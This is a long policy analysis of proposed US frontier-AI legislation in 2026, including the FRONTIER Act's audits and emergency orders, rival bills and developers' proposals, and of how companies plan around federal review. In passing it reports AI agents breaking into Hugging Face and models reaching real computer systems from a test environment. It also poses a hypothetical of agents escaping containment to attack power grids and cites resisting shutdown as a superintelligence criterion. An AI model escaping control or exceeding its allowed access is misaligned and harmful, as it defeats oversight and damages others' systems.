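Some individual cases are clearer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document, a rather short one, about three weeks later. The company had called the release experimental, and the 2023 text did not say whether a report had to appear on the day of release. OpenAI promised separately in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling very capable AI. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in May 2024 that the team responsible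 never received that share. OpenAI had never published a schedule or a way to count the computing power, so outsiders could not have detected the shortfall themselves.

The 2023 commitments had some effect. Several developers gave government testers early access to their models and published long safety reports, though no federal law required it. But companies might have done part of this anyway, to satisfy customers or keep good researchers, and the scores can't show how much of it the commitments caused.

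The Accord improves on the 2023 commitments by setting dates for some of its promises, but it is worse on disclosure, because in 2023 the companies at least promised to publish reports. They also said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. No such federal regulation exists, so the five Accord signatories that also made the 2023 commitments arguably still owe the public those reports. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments. Each company could start doing this for the Accord by naming its auditor on December 31.

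## The FRONTIER Act and rival bills in Congress

The companies that signed the Accord left room for Congress to turn the Accord's controls and audits into law. Two months earlier, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would do much of this. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop using a dangerous model, even one the developer has never released.

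### Three tiers of developers

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
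| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a verifier, licensed by Commerce, to assess risks continuously |

The revenue and spending figures include affiliates, so a lab inside a larger group can't stay in a lower tier by keeping its own revenue small.

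The public report on a new model would cover its intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details but would have to send Commerce a full copy. Developers wouldn't have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, but large developers would have to send Commerce a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in would have belonged in such a summary.

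### Audits and assessments

An auditor would check each year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days, whereas the Accord requires no publication.

The licensed verifier has a harder job than an auditor because it must judge whether the framework itself is good enough. If an alarm is set to go off after 1,000 attempts to reach outside computers, an auditor could pass it because it works reliably, but a verifier would have to decide whether 1,000 is a sensible number.

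Verifiers would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will do about any weakness, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether that is adequate. Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be dangerous, unless the verifier had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty for careless work.

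The standard they would apply is a comparison of costs and benefits. A developer has reduced risk to an acceptable level if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose that a model will probably bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

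The model passes easily, although many people would refuse a 1 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits. Verifiers also have little to measure under the standard, since nobody has good estimates of either number. Commerce could make the standard more precise when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

The bill doesn't clearly require a developer to carry out a verifier's recommendations. The developer must describe its response and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, so refusing could embarrass it, but Commerce would have few ways to make it comply before a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, asked Congress for more tools to make companies fix the problems verifiers find early.

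### Incident reports and fines

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public could also report incidents through the same confidential channel.

The bill lists loss of control among the events a developer must report but doesn't define the term. A developer might argue that an agent that briefly got around an internet filter was never out of control. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the original sponsors, asked for new language on containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

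Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a new one. A developer that reported an incident ten days late could owe $10 million, more than three times the highest state penalty for a single violation. The U.S. Attorney General and any state attorneys general who opt in could sue for the fines.

### One emergency order from finding to review

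The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". As in New York and Illinois, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Under the bill, the incident must involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

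Suppose the bill is law, and on June 1, 2028, AI agents escape from an internal test and start breaking into power companies' control systems. The developer reports this two days later.

| Date in 2028 | Step | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| June 6 | The Secretary serves a provisional order that stops internal use of the model | Takes effect immediately; he can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent |
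| June 9 | Congress receives a copy | Three days after the order |
| June 16 | The developer asks for a hearing | Ten days after service |
| July 16 | The Secretary, after the hearing, upholds the order | 30 days after the request |
| July 20 | He issues a final order with a written finding | Before the provisional order expires on July 21, after 45 days |
| July 21 | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | The court must set a schedule within ten days |
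| October 18 | The final order expires | 90 days after he issued it, unless he renews it on a new finding |

The order must describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. At the hearing, Commerce must show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. These requirements improve on the export-control letter of June 2026, which gave Anthropic no details of the security concern.

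But the Secretary, or an officer he chooses, decides whether his own order was justified. The developer in this example must wait 44 days before it can ask a judge to review the evidence. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, ordinary court review may never become available. The bill lets a developer claim earlier that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is less clear whether a company could use this exception to argue that a particular order punished it for criticizing the government.

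The word "imminent" may also mean less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending," so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself is not close. A Secretary could argue that a model with dangerous hacking skills presents such a risk every day, even if nobody is about to use it for an attack. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that the harm itself is likely to happen soon.

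Anyone who violates an order that binds them could owe up to $10 million a day. Three weeks of one violation would cost at most $210 million, which might be less than the sales a leading developer would lose by complying. The stronger deterrents are a court order to comply and up to ten years in prison for people who willfully violate the emergency order.

The order would also cover later versions of the model and, unless it exempted them, new models trained largely on the original's outputs. It could do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

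Finally, no other official, including the President, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would rule out some improvised restrictions, but officials could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

### Self-improvement in the November redraft

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build their own successors with little human involvement. The July text covers it only as part of the general risk from internal use. Trahan's redraft would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties specific to self-improvement, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarized. As reported, these duties would give officials more information about self-improvement but would not slow it down.

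### The rival proposals

Other members of Congress would give different officials the power to stop a model, or write a ban into the statute. The table draws on a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). "Not specified" means the survey doesn't cover the point.

| Proposal | Trigger | Regulator | Power to stop a model | Enforcement |
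|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representative Ted Lieu) | Certain catastrophic incidents | Secretary of Homeland Security | Can order a shutdown; developers must keep the technical means to carry it out | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | A model meets the definition of superintelligence | A new federal agency | The statute bars release, and pauses advanced development until the agency exists | Not specified |
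| Warner framework | Not specified | NIST leads tests and verification | Not specified | A ban on software that bypasses safety controls; penalties not specified |
| Cantwell framework | Serious incidents, including loss of control and unsafe self-improvement | Not specified | Not specified | Prompt incident reports; penalties not specified |

Lieu's bill would require developers to be able to shut down a model quickly, because an order to do so is useless if they can't. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, but it would let the Commerce Secretary act before a catastrophic incident. Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security could act only once a system had caused one. Congress could combine the shutdown requirement with the power to act before an incident.

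The scope of the Sanders-Casar bill depends on whether a model must meet all of its criteria or only one. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If one is enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face already met the definition. If all are required, developers could build models that come very close to meeting the definition before the ban applied.

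Warner's and Cantwell's documents are broader policy frameworks. The incident reports Cantwell proposes could fit into the FRONTIER Act fairly easily. Warner would give the testing work to NIST, which already houses the government's testing center.

Some members would rely on the courts instead of a regulator. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, as does Trahan in a separate bill. Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, which neither the Accord nor the FRONTIER Act does. But liability works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

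### What the companies ask for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more than the June 2026 order provides. Eight days after President Trump signed it, he called for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On November 30, Amodei published five principles for a federal statute in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the principles in detail. The FRONTIER Act's July text contains only some of them.

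| Amodei's principle | Closest provision in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release | Safety frameworks and quarterly summaries for large developers |
| Mandatory tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block unacceptable risks | Licensed verifiers, but Commerce can stop a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk |
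| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | Verifiers get access on request |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one | None |
| Power to block training or deployment when capabilities pass set thresholds without matching progress on safety | None |

Under the fourth and most unusual principle, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compared the principle to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

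A fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model. With a 90-day wait, it can use its newest model for only the last 30 days of work on the successor, or a quarter of the time. With a 60-day wait, it can use the model for half of the time, and with the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself, for 88 percent. If AI assistance cut the development time to 60 days, even the shorter legal wait of 60 days would prevent the company from using a model to build its immediate successor. Research could still continue with help from older models.

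The exemption would be difficult to police because a tool that finds errors in training code can make a model both safer and more capable. An embedded evaluator would have a better chance of spotting abuse than an auditor who came once a year, so the third and fourth principles probably depend on each other.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, which fits Trahan's redraft better than the July bill. He would keep companies liable for damage even when they follow the rules.

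A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published "Humans Must Retain Control Over the Future". According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), they proposed flexible limits on how far AI can surpass people. A company would have to show that it can handle the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. It would start by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

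OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers being better. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. For example, one model might treat a word as a single piece and give it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another might split the same word into two pieces and give each a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, even though both models give the whole word the same probability.

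Perplexity is also a poor measure of particular dangers. Training after the initial stage can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a regulator would also need to test dangerous skills directly.

The two companies differ most on enforcement. Amodei asks for agencies, licensed auditors and power to block models. The OpenAI statement, as UA.News described it, does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. In June, OpenAI had published a separate blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) reviewed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

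### Would such rules protect large firms?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, replied to Amodei that rules aimed at laboratories with many lawyers let those laboratories write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In 2025, David Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it.

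The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a related case on behalf of the startups it invests in. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) wanted Congress to punish harmful uses of AI and warned that large incumbents would control the market if there were no startups to challenge them. But their plan also included a national transparency standard and protection against catastrophic cyber risks.

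Compliance takes a larger share of smaller companies' revenue. Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million. A developer at the bottom of the bill's large tier, with $50 million in revenue over three years, would spend about 12 percent of its annual revenue on the audit, while a company at the bottom of the very large tier would spend about 0.1 percent. But to be in the large tier, the smaller developer must also spend at least $333 million a year on AI, and the audit would add at most 0.6 percent to that spending. A startup that builds products on other companies' models would owe nothing.

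Regulatory capture seems more likely in the detailed rules, such as those on who may become a verifier. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, partly because of how it treated state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, countered that real capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the debate over AI is public.

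The waiting period doesn't fit the accusation very well, because it would hold back the company with the most capable models and give competitors time to catch up. Anthropic might still expect to gain if it thought other leading companies would be slower to meet the rules.

### The case against a new statute

President Trump has argued that strict rules would let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The objection has some force, because the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of Amodei's essay. A rule that delayed American models by 90 days would use up between a quarter and half of that lead, and more if it delayed every generation. Amodei would pair the rules with a halt on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and would cut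 off Chinese access to data centers in other countries. His plan depends on controls that the administration has partly loosened, although Congress was considering stricter ones in November.

The Cato Institute worries more about American officials. Its paper *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* warned that they could use a power to shut down models to censor companies whose models produce content the government dislikes. Cato preferred narrow laws and limits on executive power, and welcomed the President's veto as a check on heavier regulation. If Congress did pass a safety bill, Cato wanted it to set a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and have a judge hear the government's case for any shutdown.

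But officials can use discretion even without an AI safety law, as they did in June when they took Anthropic's models offline and persuaded OpenAI to restrict a release. A well-drafted statute could restrain them by requiring evidence and limiting how long an order lasts. The July bill does part of this, but it allows 45 days without ordinary court review, which falls short of what Cato wants. Congress could require a judge to approve each provisional order within a few days, much as judges approve search warrants, while letting the Secretary act first in an emergency.

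Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Casar replied to Amodei that slowing down isn't enough and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a ban or pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first. The disagreement is about whether good engineering and enough time can make a model much more capable than people safe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts his answer instead of arguing for it.

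### The votes

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills from the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. At the time, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined bill. Trahan was still rewriting the text in November, so that schedule looks very hard to keep.

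Bills that have not passed both chambers and reached the President die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Members can reintroduce them in the new Congress under new numbers, but the committees have to start again.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House to 173 for Republicans, and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, it needs this much Republican help:

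| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End a Senate filibuster, which can block a final vote | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Four Republican votes in the Senate seem attainable. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have pushed for action on AI. Getting eleven would require a quarter of the party's senators to vote against a president from their own party. Wiblin, who favors strong rules, thought an override would be hard without weakening the bill.

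Democrats may not all agree either. When the June draft appeared, the Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, rejected it as a basis for talks (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Preemption also divides Republicans. Representative Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. Trahan's weaker preemption clause could win over members like these, but she might lose Obernolte, industry support and any chance of the President's signature.

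Disclosure and outside audits have the best prospects. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support them. Wiblin also thought incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protections and kill switches might attract large majorities in both parties.

Supporters could also attach a few provisions to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization. To block them, the President would have to veto the whole defense bill. In November, members were already trying to add chip export controls to it. A short incident-reporting requirement would fit such a bill much better than the whole FRONTIER Act, which would probably draw objections from every committee that claims jurisdiction over AI.

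### Which committee gets the bill

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Lieu's proposal gives its shutdown power to Homeland Security, so the committees that oversee that department would expect a role if Congress merged the two bills.

Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, wrote that some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen on December 1. Van Hollen had supported a joint committee on AI, while Schumer had not taken a position on one.

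A special panel could build expertise and settle conflicts between bills. But disputes over its membership and powers could take months, and the existing committees might still insist on reviewing its work. A new House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members from both parties, will help write bills, but it is an informal group and can't send them to the floor.

### Powers that would still need rules

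Some of the FRONTIER Act's duties would depend on the Commerce Department even after the President signed it. The table assumes he signs the July text on March 1, 2027.

| Power or duty | What Commerce must do first | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | Nothing | March 1, 2027 |
| Public report with each new model | Nothing; a rule on which later changes need a report is due by August 28, 2027 | March 1, 2027 |
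| 72-hour incident reports | Open a reporting channel | By August 28, 2027 |
| Safety frameworks and annual audits | Nothing; a rule on the minimum content of frameworks is due by August 28, 2027 | March 1, 2028 |
| Assessments by licensed verifiers | Write licensing rules by August 28, 2027, then license a verifier | A year after the first license |

The verifiers' work is the most exposed to delay because it has no fixed starting date. If Commerce finished the licensing rules on time and issued the first license three months later, very large developers would need a verifier by November 28, 2028. If the rules took 13 months, the Cato Institute's median, the date would move to July 2029, after the next president takes office. If they took four years, the average in GAO's 2009 study, it would be June 2032.

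A court can order an agency to act when it misses a statutory deadline, so this timetable has more force than one in an executive order. But lawsuits take time, and a new administration could write weak rules or license very few verifiers. Congress could reduce the delay by letting Commerce provisionally approve qualified evaluators as soon as the bill became law.

Similarly, Congress could write Amodei's proposed waiting period into the statute if it could define a much more capable model clearly enough, but an agency such as CAISSI would have to set the capability thresholds in his fifth principle. Until it did, nobody could block a model for crossing them.

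Under the July bill, the emergency power would therefore take effect at least a year before most of the routine checks. During that time the Secretary could suspend a model, but there would be no licensed verifiers to advise him on whether to do so.

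## How companies plan without published rules

Until Congress passes a statute and the checks under it begin, developers have to plan around a testing framework that officials have described to only a few of them. They also have to plan for powers, such as export controls, that officials can use without warning.

### Decisions that depend on the rules

A developer has to reserve computing capacity, set prices and prepare customers weeks before a launch. When OpenAI previewed GPT‑5.6 on June 26, it published prices for all three models in the series and announced that the largest, Sol, would run on Cerebras chips in July. But it could promise general release only "in the coming weeks". The June 2026 order limits government access to 30 days but sets no time limit for the rest of the review, so developers can't plan for it.

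**Staff and computing power.** In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the testers' questions about GPT‑5.6, according to Quartz (2026). People with these skills are scarce, and those who work on tests are not improving the next model. A developer also needs to know whether officials will use its model remotely or want a copy of the weights. Remote access may take a few engineers, while handing over a copy could require a secure facility that takes months to build.

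A company that builds a product on an AI model may want its contract to cover a loss of access. After Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A bank with foreign employees might now ask for a contract that promises a refund or a replacement model if the government cuts off access. The developer will probably promise access only as far as the law allows, which leaves most of the risk with the bank. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* considered the lack of a set process for government approval the main lesson for business buyers.

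Safeguards can also affect contracts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and it admitted that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A hospital that wants its data deleted at once can't find out whether the testing framework treats such monitoring as a condition of a good review. If it does, the hospital should look for another supplier. Otherwise, the hospital could try to negotiate.

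**Model weights.** People briefed on the framework said that it exempts open-weight models, but officials can change an unpublished exemption without telling anyone. A developer that publishes its weights can't withdraw the model if it has misjudged the rules, so this is a bigger problem for it than for a developer that keeps its weights private. The exemption might also encourage a developer whose model is close to the threshold to publish the weights to avoid the review and the strict security that reportedly comes with it.

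### What delayed models in 2026

The federal government caused some of the best-known delays of 2026, but the longest ones were Anthropic's own choice.

| Delay | Length | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held Mythos back from general release | About four months, February to June | Anthropic |
| Anthropic switched off Fable 5 | 18 days until the government lifted its restriction on June 30; users regained access the next day | The Commerce Department, though Anthropic chose how to comply |
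| OpenAI limited GPT‑5.6 to about 20 partners | 13 days, June 26 to July 9 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Anthropic postponed its next large training run | At least six weeks, November to January | Anthropic |

**Fable 5.** The Commerce Department's export-control letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The company could not screen out foreign users, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic had by then spent about seven weeks working with the Treasury, Commerce and several White House and security offices on the approach behind the June order, but this evidently did not give it time to prepare.

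In his letter ending the restriction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). He also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). A White House official has insisted that developers need no such permission. But a developer planning its next launch would be wise to allow time for Lutnick's approval, because his department can impose another restriction.

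The **GPT‑5.6** case is harder to classify because OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access one customer at a time during the preview. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval, and that federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Ghaffary and Eastland linked the restricted release to the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier.

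But OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a gradual release. It cited the model's greatly improved capabilities and the limits of its tests, and it wanted to see whether the safeguards would interfere with ordinary work. OpenAI might therefore have delayed general release for some of the 13 days even without a request from the federal government.

OpenAI reportedly submitted its next flagship model, GPT‑6 Astra, for federal review too. A company that takes part in a federal review is responding to federal policy, even when the law doesn't require it to. It is unclear how long the review took or whether it changed the release date.

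On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. No federal rule or request seems to have played a part. However, Anthropic is asking Congress to slow the whole industry, so it has an obvious interest in showing that a delay is bearable.

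Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects are continuing, UA.News reported, so the company will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

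Tech Trenches, a skeptical engineer's blog, pointed out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't see when training begins. Anthropic had also probably disclosed the delay already. In the prospectus for its public share sale, filed on October 26, it disclosed that it had postponed pretraining of a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches assumes that this is the same delay, which fits the dates. It also accepts that some delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

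Someone with inside access could check the dates. Anthropic had already let METR researchers review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could presumably also confirm when a training run starts if Anthropic asked it to.

The table's date for Mythos comes from an October post by Amodei, quoted by Tech Trenches, where he said Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If his account is right, Anthropic has lost far more time to its own caution than to the government. But a company can schedule staff and contracts around a delay it chooses, and Anthropic had no chance to do that on June 12.

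Some interruptions had causes other than federal policy. NDTV reported that Anthropic suspended some cyber tests and paused its riskier training after an error left a test environment connected to the internet and four of its models got into real computer systems.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the main risks to their business, so Anthropic's prospectus is a rare account of how a developer views the government. Reuters saw a draft and reported in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) that Anthropic listed the President's February order that federal agencies stop using its models, the Pentagon's supply-chain designation and the June export restriction. Anthropic warned that similar actions could happen again and could drive away customers whatever their outcome. It also said that changing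 AI laws make it uncertain what it can develop and sell, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

These warnings show that Anthropic considers another export letter possible, but not how likely it thinks one is. They appear among 93 pages of risks, and an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* noted that companies going public commonly list a great many. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, so lawyers tend to include everything.

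Anthropic's spending commitments give a better idea of what a delay could cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is between $123 million and $176 million a day. Older models can use the same chips, so a delay wastes only part of the money. Still, the company has a strong reason to settle quickly with officials even when the officials' legal position is weak, as it did in June.

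Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that pauses in training could reduce its revenue and leave it behind its competitors. thezvi read this as telling investors that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay, which does not depend on competitors doing the same. According to Diario TI, Anthropic described the delay and its other new measures as experiments, so neither investors nor the public can count on them.

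Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors like delays.

### The cost of waiting

Regulatory uncertainty can make a company put off spending that it would later be glad to have made. In a hypothetical example, a developer can build a secure facility for government testers now for $40 million. If it waits, it pays nothing unless a rule requires the facility. In that case, it has to build in a hurry and hold back a release, which adds $30 million, for a total of $70 million.

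Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance of the rule. The average cost of waiting is:

0.5 × $70 million + 0.5 × $0 = $35 million

Building now costs $40 million whether or not the rule is issued, so the developer waits. Building now is worth the cost only if the chance of the rule is above 40/70, or about 57 percent.

If officials announced their decision before the developer had to choose, it would build only when the rule required it:

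0.5 × $40 million + 0.5 × $0 = $20 million

The uncertainty therefore costs the developer $15 million on average. It also hurts everyone else if the rule comes, because the facility opens late and officials test the model either late or with worse tools. The government could avoid much of this without a finished rule. A credible statement that made the rule 60 percent likely would raise the average cost of waiting to $42 million, so the developer would start building.

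The calculation changes if the facility is useful even without a federal rule. If it saved the developer $6 million in the meantime by catching faults before customers did, building now would cost a net $34 million, slightly less than waiting. This helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which have customers to satisfy and incidents to avoid, spend heavily on tests that no federal rule requires. Uncertainty should most discourage spending that only a regulator wants, such as secure rooms for officials or records in a particular federal format.

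Economists have found that companies in general invest less when policy is uncertain. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook (2012), in *Political Uncertainty and Corporate Investment Cycles*, looked at companies' capital spending around 248 national elections in 48 countries between 1980 and 2005. Companies invested 4.8 percent less on average in election years than in other years, after the study accounted for economic conditions and growth opportunities. Elections are a useful test because many countries fix the date in advance, so a weak economy can't be why they were held.

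Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting articles in ten large American newspapers that used words for the economy, uncertainty and policy together. In their statistical model, a rise in the index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 was followed by a fall of about 6 percent in gross investment. Cause and effect are harder to separate here, because bad economic news can lead newspapers to write about uncertainty and companies to cut spending.

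These studies support the direction of the invented example but give little indication of its size. They measure all capital spending, most of it by ordinary companies, while this section is about safety tests at a handful of AI developers. Anthropic's cloud contracts suggest that uncertainty about federal rules has not stopped it from investing in computing power, which it will need under almost any rule. Frontier developers also have competitors only a few months behind, so they lose more by waiting than a typical manufacturer does. Finally, a company can put off a factory until after an election because it knows the date, but no one knows when, or whether, the White House will publish the framework.

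### Does secrecy favor incumbents?

Stan agreed with the coalition behind the September letter that secrecy favors the biggest laboratories, because they are the ones that know the rules. In the invented example, a developer whose government contacts tell it early whether it needs the facility pays $20 million on average, and a competitor without such contacts pays $35 million. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the $15 million difference equals about two hours of its revenue in that quarter. For a challenger with $60 million in annual revenue, the difference is a quarter of that revenue.

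Large developers also have better access to government officials when something goes wrong. A startup with 40 employees would be unlikely to get a meeting. OpenAI could discuss its release with two cabinet secretaries, and Anthropic sent Tom Brown, one of its founders, to negotiate with Lutnick.

Companies may also shape the tests. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has invited other developers to join and promised government testers staff, computing power and evaluation methods. This is useful work that the government could hardly do alone. But if officials adopt the scale, smaller developers will face a test that their largest competitors designed, and they may not know this if the framework is unpublished.

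The events of 2026 don't fit the argument very well, however. The two developers whose releases the government is known to have restricted, Anthropic and OpenAI, are incumbents, and officials restricted them because their models were the most capable. Most small AI companies build products on someone else's model or train models far too weak to need a review, so the framework affects them mainly as customers who might lose access. If the leaks are right, developers of open-weight models don't have to go through the review, which gives them an advantage over closed competitors.

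The likely losers are a smaller group of well-funded challengers that keep their weights private and whose next model might be covered. An investor could ask such a company whether the government will hold up its product, and the founders would have no good answer. They can ask the NSA about their model under the June order, but they can't learn the rest of the procedure in advance. There seems to be no public example of a challenger postponing or abandoning a model for this reason, but that is weak evidence that none has, because a company would rarely announce such a decision.

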